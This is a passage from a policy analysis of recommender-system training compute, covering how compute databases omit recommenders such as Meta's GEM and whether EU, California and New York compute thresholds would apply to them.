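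Parameter counts cause a different kind of error. An early version of Epoch AI's guide gives a formula for dense models that multiplies 6 by the number of connections and the number of training examples. Suppose someone applied it to all the parameters of the 12-trillion-parameter DLRM, with the 100 billion samples assumed earlier:

6 × 12 trillion × 100 billion = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That figure would have made it the largest known training run of 2021 by a wide margin. Counting only the arithmetic the model performs gives 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP, about five million times less. Epoch AI avoids this mistake by counting embedding lookups as zero FLOP.

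Large parameter counts should, if anything, make recommenders easier to find, because several of Epoch AI's searches select for models with many parameters. The largest model in Malik's data has 100 trillion parameters and is probably a recommender, because models usually reach that size through embedding tables. The 2,091 models with a parameter count average 106 billion parameters each, or about 222 trillion in total, so this one model accounts for about 45% of the total.

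### Earlier surveys and other trackers

The database grew out of the work behind *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which covers 123 systems. Sevilla and colleagues grouped recommenders under "Other" with drawing, speech, driving, robotics and several more fields, because each had fewer than ten systems. The category had only 19 systems from 2009 to 2022, too few to show a separate trend for recommendation. They also warn that their selection favours academic publications over closed commercial systems.

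*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) studied the parameter counts of 238 models and merged any field with fewer than 15 systems into "Other". It treated Word2Vec, a 2014 language system with about 10 billion parameters, as an outlier because word embeddings have very different characteristics from the other models. The same reasoning would apply to most recommenders. Leaving them out of a trend in parameter counts can be sensible, but the trend then describes only models whose parameters are used mainly for arithmetic rather than table lookup.

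Other trackers are not independent checks because they share so much data. Sevilla and colleagues incorporated parts of three earlier collections (the Akronomicon, Computer Progress and AI Tracker). Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* also credits a directory of language models, a Chinese language-model leaderboard and a Stanford project that maps foundation models and the models derived from them.

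A recommender missing from Epoch AI's database will also be missing from charts that use its data. One of the best-known charts of training compute, Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, uses a copy of the database from 26 November 2026. Stanford's AI Index, an annual report, also cites Epoch AI's research, and its 2024 edition included training-cost estimates from a joint study.

### What the omission changes

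Including recommenders would barely change the trends in the largest training runs. No published evidence suggests that any recommender before GEM was a frontier model by Epoch AI's definition, and GEM would come close only if it trained for a full year. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and adding GEM would raise that number by at most one.

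Adding more recommenders to the databases would change the average trend slightly. Most published recommender runs are smaller than recent language-model runs, so they would lower the average for their years. Sevilla and colleagues argue that adding smaller models evenly across time would shift a trend line down without changing its slope. The added recommenders would come mostly from recent years, which could make growth look a little slower, but a few dozen more entries among thousands can't have much effect.

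Adding recommenders wouldn't change the database's total compute much either. Malik's average of 1.64 × 10^24 FLOP across 1,379 models implies a total of about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP. A year of GEM at the central estimate would add just under 3%. The largest runs of HSTU, Wukong, Kunlun and PLUM would together add about 0.02%.

But that total is tiny compared with what the world's AI chips can do. The roughly 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, running at 40% of their peak 16-bit rate, could repeat every training run with a recorded compute figure since the 1950s in about four days. Nearly all AI computing goes to work that the database was never meant to record, such as serving models, running experiments, and training models too small or too secret to appear.

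Public databases leave out most of the compute used for recommendation. Meta's core business had about 830,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If those chips ran all year at 9% MFU, the middle of the range for older recommenders, they would do about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP, as much as all the training runs with recorded figures combined. The real amount is probably lower, because Meta keeps spare capacity for busy hours. Still, estimating recommendation's share of AI computing from its share of database entries or recorded FLOP would give an answer close to zero.

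Estimates of who has AI computing power depend on the dataset used. Epoch AI's figures on chip owners count all of Meta's chips, including any that run recommenders. Its figures on chip users cover only five developers of language models and leave out Meta's core business. The model database is the least suitable for these estimates because it lists models rather than fleets of chips. OpenAI has 108 entries in Malik's data and ByteDance has 36, but these counts are a poor guide to the relative size of their fleets. Kuaishou, which built OneRec, is not among the 15 organisations with the most entries.

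## Would the compute thresholds in AI law cover a large recommender?

The compute thresholds in AI law probably wouldn't cover a large recommender. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all have thresholds for training compute. In the EU and California, these thresholds apply only to models general enough for many different tasks, and New York's amended law appears to have the same restriction. A recommender like GEM, which predicts clicks and purchases, isn't that kind of model, however much compute Meta uses to train it.

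GEM could well use enough training compute to be covered by some of these laws. The table shows how long GEM would take to reach each threshold at the central estimate of its training rate, with the times for the high and low estimates in brackets. These times apply if Meta trains GEM on the whole cluster without a break and all of this compute counts toward the thresholds.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Time for GEM to reach it | What keeps GEM out |
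|---|---|---|---|
| EU indicator for general-purpose models | 10^23 | 14 hours (3 to 39 hours) | definition |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 57 days (13 to 164 days) | definition |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | 19 months (4 months to 4.5 years) | definition, and perhaps size |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | 19 months (4 months to 4.5 years) | probably definition, and perhaps size |

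### What the EU means by a general-purpose model

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models, and the compute thresholds are in the rules for models. A recommender is an AI system, since the definition of that term in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists "recommendations" among a system's possible outputs. The rules for AI systems depend instead on the risks those systems pose.

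A general-purpose model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems. GEM arguably meets the last condition, because hundreds of smaller models use what it has learned. But they all use it to choose advertisements, and GEM's own task is to predict how a person will respond to one.

The act gives no practical test for generality, so the European Commission proposed one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). A model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 because it is roughly the compute used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. It included language because models can use it to communicate,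 store knowledge and reason. GEM's training would pass 10^23 FLOP within a day or two, but GEM can't generate language, images or video.

The guidelines don't include a recommender among their examples, but two of the examples are similar: a model trained only to play chess or video games, and a model trained only to simulate weather or physical systems. Each used 10^24 FLOP, ten times the indicator. The Commission considers both out of scope because they can't generate language, images or video and can do only a narrow set of tasks. If playing many different video games counts as a narrow set of tasks, then predicting clicks and purchases for millions of different products should too.

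The best argument for coverage comes from recital 98, part of the act's explanatory introduction. It describes as general those models that have at least a billion parameters and are trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". Self-supervision means the training targets come from the data itself, as when a language model learns to predict the next word. Meta's largest HSTU recommender had up to 1.5 trillion parameters and learned in a similar way from sequences of people's actions. Read literally, the recital could therefore cover this model, especially since the text does not distinguish dense parameters from embedding-table entries. The Commission cites the recital in support of its approach but still added the condition on what a model can generate, so it evidently doesn't consider size and self-supervision enough.

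A model can also meet the indicator without being general-purpose, and a model that fails it is still general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Applying the second exception to GEM would require evidence that it can do much more than predict responses to advertisements.

The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The first known inquiries have involved language-model developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.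 How the act's rules for AI models apply to recommenders seems to be untested.

### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the amendments address problems such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems and added prohibited practices, but they do not appear to have changed the definition of a general-purpose model or the 10^25 threshold. The Commission does not appear to have revised its guidelines since 2025.

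One amendment does affect recommenders, because it gives the Commission sole responsibility for enforcing the act on AI systems that are part of very large online platforms, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). The EU has designated these platforms, which include Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, under another law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission therefore now supervises both these platforms' recommenders and the developers of general-purpose models. But it supervises the recommenders as AI systems, so their training compute makes no difference.

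### Above 10^25 FLOP

The act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The model's provider has to evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

Passing this threshold would have no legal effect for GEM, because the presumption applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate general-purpose models as having systemic risk without relying on the threshold. It can't designate a recommender that falls outside that definition, even though large recommenders score very high on some of the criteria in Annex XIII of the act, such as the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the number of users.

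If the Commission did consider a recommender general-purpose, Meta could still contest the systemic-risk classification, but it would have to prove that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. The duties would apply while the Commission reviewed Meta's arguments. Meta would have a strong case for a model that can't write, reason in words or program, although the Commission also takes into account how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

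Keeping a model in-house would not exempt it from the rules. They apply to models placed on the EU market, and the Commission includes models used only inside a company if they are essential to a service for others or affect people's rights. Meta does not sell GEM itself, but uses it to improve the advertising service it sells.

### Counting compute when training never stops

If a recommender did count as general-purpose, and Meta trained it continuously at GEM's central rate and deployed it after 30 days, its training compute would be half the systemic-risk threshold at deployment and more than six times the threshold after a year. It would therefore cross the threshold only if training compute used after deployment counts.

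Recital 111 of the act describes cumulative compute as including compute for activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". On a narrow reading, any training after the company first used the model, including streaming training, would not count.

The Commission takes a broader view. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with a large pre-training run and includes anything the same provider later does to the model, even after it is on the market. The provider has to monitor the model's compute throughout. The count should include all compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters, as streaming training does. Compute still counts even if newer data has overwritten what the model learned from it.

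Under this approach, a streaming recommender's total can only rise. Even a model that used as much compute each year as GPT-3's entire training would pass 10^25 FLOP after 32 years. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that its model will pass it. If streaming training runs at a steady rate, the provider can easily predict when the model will pass the threshold, so the duty to notify could begin long before then.

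A company could restart the compute count by training a new model from random weights. At GEM's central rate, a 50-day run uses about 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so a company that did this every 50 days would stay below the threshold. If it started from the old model's weights instead, the earlier compute would still count.

Under the guidelines, all operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would not lower the total. Recalculating intermediate results to save memory does not count. Experiments that contribute to a model only through what engineers learn from them do not count either, so most of the dozens of comparison runs behind a model like Wukong would be excluded.

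It is unclear whether a court would accept the Commission's broad reading of "cumulative". This matters more for recommenders than for most language models, because so much of a recommender's training happens after deployment.

### Small models that learn from a large one

Under the guidelines, some of GEM's compute may also count towards the smaller advertising models that learn from it.

If a small model is trained to imitate GEM's predictions, the compute used to train GEM need not count towards the small model's total, because the guidelines explicitly exclude the training of a parent model used in distillation. But if the small model reuses some of GEM's weights, the compute used to train those weights does count. Two advertising models that do the same job could therefore have very different totals.

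The guidelines include the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. GEM's predictions are arguably this kind of data when smaller models learn from them, but the guidelines don't specify whether predictions used in distillation count. They also don't specify whether several small models that learn from the same prediction should each count its full compute. A forward pass of the published Kunlun model takes 155 billion FLOP. If GEM used the same amount, a small model would have to learn from about 65 trillion of GEM's predictions for those alone to bring the small model's total to 10^25 FLOP.

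None of this makes an advertising model general-purpose. It would matter only for a recommender that met the definition for another reason, such as being able to write.

### A recommender that can still write

Recommenders built from language models are the most likely to meet the EU's definition. Google's PLUM started as a Gemini model, and its training compute probably exceeds 10^23 FLOP, so whether such a model qualifies depends on what it can still do after its additional training.

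A model that can generate text is not necessarily general-purpose under the guidelines. They describe a speech-to-text model trained with 10^24 FLOP. It meets the indicator because it generates text, but the Commission does not consider it general-purpose if transcription is all it can do competently. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about a sound-effects model that can also produce low-quality speech.

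By analogy, a recommender would be out of scope if its text was mostly garbled or if it could only write short explanations of its recommendations. A recommender that could still translate, summarise and answer questions well would probably be in scope, even if the company used it only to recommend videos, because the definition concerns what a model can do. The company could check for these abilities with ordinary language-model tests, but outsiders usually couldn't.

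The Commission counts code as text and speech as audio, but its guidelines don't mention the tokens for videos or products that some of these recommenders produce. A list of videos is not language in the ordinary sense, so a model that could produce only such tokens would probably not meet the indicator.

PLUM raises another problem because Google made both the original model and the recommender. Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, later development by the same provider does not create a new model. Read literally, the rule makes PLUM a late stage of a general-purpose Gemini model, with the same legal status. But the transcription example suggests that the Commission would judge PLUM by what it can do now. The guidelines do not resolve this conflict, which seems to be untested.

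The systemic-risk threshold is easier to apply. Pre-training a model with PLUM's 900 million active parameters on 36 trillion tokens, as much data as any of the Commission's example models used, would take about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding the estimated 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP for a year of production training brings the total to about a tenth of the threshold. A recommender of PLUM's size would therefore stay out of the systemic-risk class for years, even if it counted as general-purpose.

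A company that adapts someone else's language model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the change is significant, which normally means using more than a third of the original training compute. One of the Commission's example models has 2.6 billion parameters and took 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so the threshold for modifying it would be 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's largest PLUM fine-tuning run, at 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, would have been well above that. A company above the threshold would have duties only for its modification, and only if the resulting recommender was still general-purpose.

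If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for one with systemic risk. A month of training at GEM's central rate would exceed both.

### Executive Order 14110

In the United States, the 10^26 threshold dates from Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report their training plans and safety tests to the federal government. Until officials set more detailed conditions, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

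The order's definition required broad training data, tens of billions of parameters, usefulness in a wide range of contexts, and strong performance at tasks that could seriously threaten security, such as helping someone design a biological weapon. A large recommender would easily have had enough parameters because of its embedding tables, but it would not have met the conditions on range of use and dangerous tasks. The definition would therefore have excluded GEM regardless of its compute.

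The order separately required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre that could perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. About 44,000 Nvidia B200s would have reached this at their nominal 16-bit peak. A cluster of that size would have been covered even if it trained only recommenders.

### California's SB 53

California kept the 10^26 figure in its own law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis, describes frontier models as "the largest and most powerful" AI systems. The law itself is narrower. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model must be a foundation model, which has to meet three conditions:

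- "trained on a broad data set"
- "designed for generality of output"
- "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks"

Meta calls GEM a foundation model, but that label has no legal effect. The law doesn't define "broad" data, and GEM's training data might qualify because it includes the behaviour of billions of people towards all kinds of advertisements. The clearest obstacle is the condition on output, because Meta designed GEM to produce something very specific, the probability of a click or a purchase. The condition on tasks would also be hard to meet, since the hundreds of models that learn from GEM all work on advertising.

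GEM might also use too little training compute to be covered, because a year of training would exceed 10^26 FLOP only towards the high end of the estimates. But the law sets no time limit for adding up compute, so GEM would eventually pass the threshold if all of its training counted.

The law does not settle whether all of this compute would count. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Streaming training could be a single original run that never ends or a long series of fine-tuning steps, and the compute would add up either way. A company could reply that "other" implies that fine-tuning counts only when it is material, and that no single day's update is. But a model could then change completely over several years without any of the updates counting, so a court might well reject this argument.

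The main duties in California's law apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Meta takes in over a hundred times that amount each quarter. Using GEM only in-house would reduce Meta's obligations more in California than in the EU, because California requires a transparency report when a developer makes a frontier model available to a third party, and Meta does not offer GEM to anyone else. If GEM did count as a frontier model, Meta would still have to publish a safety framework that covered it and send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using it internally. These duties concern weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and loss of control, most of which have little to do with ranking advertisements.

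California and the EU may treat a recommender that can still write differently. The EU's test depends on what a model can do, whereas California's condition on output depends on what the developer designed it to do. A language model turned into a recommender might keep its ability to write but not meet California's condition, because its developer redesigned it for one purpose. If a company used its own language model, and that model had already passed 10^26 operations, those operations would count toward the recommender's total. It would then be unclear whether California's condition applies to the design of the original model or that of the recommender.

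A company that adapts someone else's model is less likely to be covered, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". An online shop that fine-tuned another company's very large language model would probably not become a frontier developer unless it used more than 10^26 operations itself.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The list does not include the definition of a foundation model, so lowering the threshold alone would not bring in GEM. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. They currently can't verify this for a recommender, as the range of 4 months to 4.5 years for GEM shows.

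### New York's RAISE Act

New York nearly adopted a threshold without a generality test. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. GEM would have fallen outside that definition only because its training run was too small. At the central rate, reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 55 million GPU-hours, which would cost more than $100 million if each GPU-hour cost more than about $1.80.

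The same bill covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million, so it might also have covered some of the smaller models that learn from GEM. The EU's guidelines, by contrast, exclude the parent model's training when counting a distilled model's compute.

Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and the legislature had agreed to amend it along the lines of California's law. The amended act appears to use California's definition of a foundation model, and its main duties were due to begin in January 2027. If it does use that definition, GEM is outside the New York law too, because of the phrase "generality of output", and the same doubts apply to streaming training and to recommenders built from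 language models. Under the act's original definition, a recommender's legal status in New York would have depended almost entirely on how much compute its developer had used.

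## Should oversight based on compute include recommenders?

Compute thresholds are a poor way to regulate recommenders, because the harm a recommender can do depends much more on how many people it reaches and what it promotes. There is a better case for making companies disclose how much compute their recommenders use, and a stronger one for including recommenders' chips in totals of AI computing capacity. These three proposals are easy to confuse:

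- **Regulation by compute:** a recommender trained with more than a set amount of compute would come under duties such as risk assessments and incident reports.
- **Disclosure:** a company would have to report its recommenders' compute, with no further duties.
- **Chip counts:** a company's or country's total AI capacity would include the chips that run recommenders.

### Thresholds as a first filter

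Regulators can't test every AI model for dangerous abilities, so they need an easy way to decide which ones to examine. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the best available measure because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can verify it without seeing the model's design.

Compute is also linked to risk, though indirectly. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring new abilities, and some abilities, such as automated hacking, could cause large-scale harm. Because each link is loose, Heim and Koessler would use compute only as an "initial filter" for general-purpose models. Closer tests would then determine what safety measures a model needs.

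Recommenders have not gained new abilities with more compute, as language models have. Wukong's prediction error fell steadily as Meta added compute, but the model only got better at the same task. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of arithmetic, at which early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are. Kunlun's training used more than 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and the model still only predicts how people will respond to advertisements.

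Heim and Koessler also consider separate thresholds for specialised models, mainly in biology. They think such a threshold makes sense only if risk in that field rises strongly with compute and few enough developers would be covered. The risk from recommenders probably doesn't rise strongly with compute, and a low threshold would cover too many developers. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, a run the size of Kunlun's costs about $23,000, which a great many businesses could afford. *Small models, big threats* (2026) includes a recommendation engine among the ordinary business workloads it uses to test tighter compute limits. It concludes that limits low enough to stop the misuse of small models would disrupt many legitimate uses.

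A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would avoid this problem, since GEM may be the only published recommender that would reach it within a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, so a few recommenders would add little work for regulators. But the duties attached to the threshold would achieve little for recommenders, since testing whether a click predictor can help with a cyberattack would be a waste of time.

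The best reply is that a more accurate recommender might be more harmful in its own way, because it can hold people's attention better. Meta says its Adaptive Ranking Model increased clicks on advertisements, and a larger model for videos might keep a vulnerable teenager watching for longer. But the effect depends on how the company uses the predictions. It could use the same model, with the same training compute, to recommend whatever a person is likely to watch longest or to show fewer distressing videos to someone who has already seen several.

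### Is compute a good guide to harm?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold. For example, the best scores of small language models on a public leaderboard rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, with no increase in the models' maximum size.

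One of Hooker's objections is that a FLOP count describes a single model, while harm usually comes from the whole system around it. This applies especially well to recommenders. Many commercial systems, including social media feeds, pass data through several models in sequence, none of which may be powerful alone. Facebook's recommenders shaped what billions of people saw around 2020, even though a model like DLRM-A probably used less than a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute.

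Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a very crude proxy for risk but reply that a first filter doesn't have to be precise. They also think that most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute at all. Rules against bias in hiring, for instance, should depend on what a company uses a model for. On this view, a compute threshold that misses a harmful recommender is a problem only if no other rule covers that recommender.

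If compute is a poor guide to the risks of language models, it is probably a worse one for recommenders. Hooker's argument therefore supports regulating recommenders in some other way rather than extending compute thresholds to them.

Hooker proposes scoring models on several measures and giving extra scrutiny to the top 5–10% each year, taking into account differences between types of model. Regulators could then compare recommenders with one another and give the number of users more weight than FLOP. But they would first have to agree on the measures and get data that companies now keep private.

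### Using reach instead

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that the AI Act's compute threshold could miss small systems that many people depend on and catch large ones that few people use. It also argues that the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to large platforms based on their number of users, identifies systemic risk better. Its examples of such risk include a recommendation algorithm that maximises engagement and creates echo chambers.

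*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested, mentions compute and the number of users as possible thresholds for deciding whom a policy covers.

Heim and Koessler see two drawbacks to user numbers. Developers often don't know them before releasing a model, and they are a poor guide to some risks, such as theft of the model. Neither drawback matters much for recommenders. Before Instagram switches on a new ranking model, it knows roughly how many people the model will reach, and a stolen click predictor would be far less dangerous than a stolen language model that can hack.

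Several laws already apply to recommenders because of their reach, their purpose or the age of their users.

| Rule | Applies to | Main requirements for recommenders |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | assess and reduce risks; offer a version that doesn't use profiling |
| China's 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms | online services in mainland China that use such algorithms | let users switch off personalised recommendations; avoid designs that encourage addiction |
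| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | social media feeds for under-18s | get parental consent for personalised feeds |
| California's SB 976 | social media feeds for under-18s | get parental consent for personalised feeds |

None of these laws uses compute as a trigger or requires companies to report it.

#### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users is about a tenth of the EU's population. Platforms above it must assess their risks at least once a year in four areas: illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, and the wellbeing of users, especially minors. The assessment must cover both recommenders and the systems that select advertisements. The act therefore reaches GEM, which affects the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, although the AI Act's thresholds probably don't cover it.

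These platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, such as a chronological feed. This duty applies whether the recommender is a simple ranking formula or a model with a trillion parameters.

A recent case against TikTok shows how regulators can challenge a recommender without knowing its compute. In November 2026, the European Commission objected in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* to a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the feed keeps recommending similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but the Commission found that it had not analysed them properly or taken adequate measures. EU officials described the case as their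 first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

The Commission had already issued preliminary findings against TikTok in February, over addictive design features such as infinite scroll, and in July, over the protection of minors (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its global turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum for providers of general-purpose models.

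Regulating by reach also has problems. Hacker and colleagues cite critics who say the Digital Services Act never defines systemic risk. It can also be unclear whether a company should assess the whole platform, one recommender or the advertising system. Enforcement is also slow. The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024, and its findings on rabbit holes are still preliminary. A compute threshold would not solve either problem, because someone would still have to show what the recommender does to people.

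#### China and the United States

China's provisions took effect in March 2022. Besides the requirements in the table, they let users control the labels an algorithm uses to describe them, and they include special protections for minors, older people and workers who get their jobs through an app. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the government, giving each algorithm's type, its use and the company's own assessment of it. By contrast, Heim and Koessler mention a draft AI law by Chinese scholars that would use training compute as one criterion for identifying "critical AI".

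New York's law will restrict feeds that use a young person's previous likes or other engagement. Its rules take effect on 25 January 2027 (Kalau, 2026, *New York's SAFE for Kids rules will restrict addictive algorithmic feeds*). Large platforms will have to use outside systems to check users' ages, and they will need parental consent to send minors notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. (Vielkind, 2026, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*; WNYC, *New Yorkers will have to prove they're adults to scroll*). California passed a similar law in 2024, and technology companies have challenged it in court.

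### Disclosing a recommender's compute

Disclosure is easier to justify than regulation because it places little burden on companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that requiring developers to register systems above a compute threshold often has no substantial downside and helps governments monitor the field. The argument concerns frontier models, but the burden would be similarly low for recommenders, because companies already have the necessary logs and a total in FLOP reveals little about a model's design. The benefit would be smaller, though, because total compute is a poor guide to a recommender's effects.

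Oversight based on compute could still help regulators notice when a system has changed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that agencies could treat a change in training compute as one sign that a product, such as AI software in a medical device, needs another review. The Digital Services Act already requires a risk assessment before a platform introduces features likely to have a critical effect on its risks. If Meta had to report GEM's fourfold increase in training compute, the Commission could ask whether the advertising system needed a new assessment. But tracking compute would miss some important changes. For example, a company that switched from predicting likes to predicting watch time could affect its users more without using any extra compute.

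A disclosure rule for recommenders would have to cover serving as well as training, since serving can use a large part of their compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the existing thresholds in the EU and the United States do not count inference. The rule would also have to specify a period over which compute is counted, because streaming training has no final total.

Checking the figures would be difficult. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes rely on companies' own numbers, without an independent technical check. Some researchers have proposed that cloud providers report their customers' compute, which they could calculate from the chip-hours they bill. This wouldn't work well for Meta or Google, which own most of the chips they use for recommendation, so auditors would need access to the companies' internal logs.

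### Counting the chips

The best reason to count recommenders' chips is that a company can use many of them to train language models, as Meta seems to have done in 2022. If Meta used a tenth of its core business's 830,000 or so H100 equivalents to train a language model for 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit rate, the run would take:

83,000 × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 40% × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP

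This is about half of Grok 4's total and well above California's threshold. Counting only the chips now used for language models would therefore understate what Meta could train.

This is not a reason to regulate recommenders, because the threshold laws would still apply to the new language model. Chip counts matter more to people who want to know what a company or country could do in the future, such as governments negotiating a limit on large training runs.

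Including recommenders would make a limit on AI chips harder to evade. If the limit applied only to chips used for language models, a company could claim that some of those chips ran recommenders, and inspectors would have to check what each one was doing. A limit on all AI chips would remove the reason to mislabel them.

The main objection to including recommenders is that the total would overstate how much computing a company could easily move to other work. Recommender chips may be spread over many data centres, and some, such as Meta's MTIA 200, are designed for inference and would be of little use for training a large language model. Meta also relies on its recommenders for most of its revenue. These are good reasons to report chip types separately, but not to leave recommenders out of the total.

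The closest legal precedent is the rule on computing clusters in the revoked Executive Order 14110. Heim and Koessler note that this kind of rule applies to anyone who has enough hardware, whether they use it to train models or to run them. But *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that the order's rule covered only clusters within a single data centre. The rule would therefore not have produced a total for a company with chips in many places. A new reporting requirement could replace Epoch AI's outside estimates of chip ownership with the companies' own figures.
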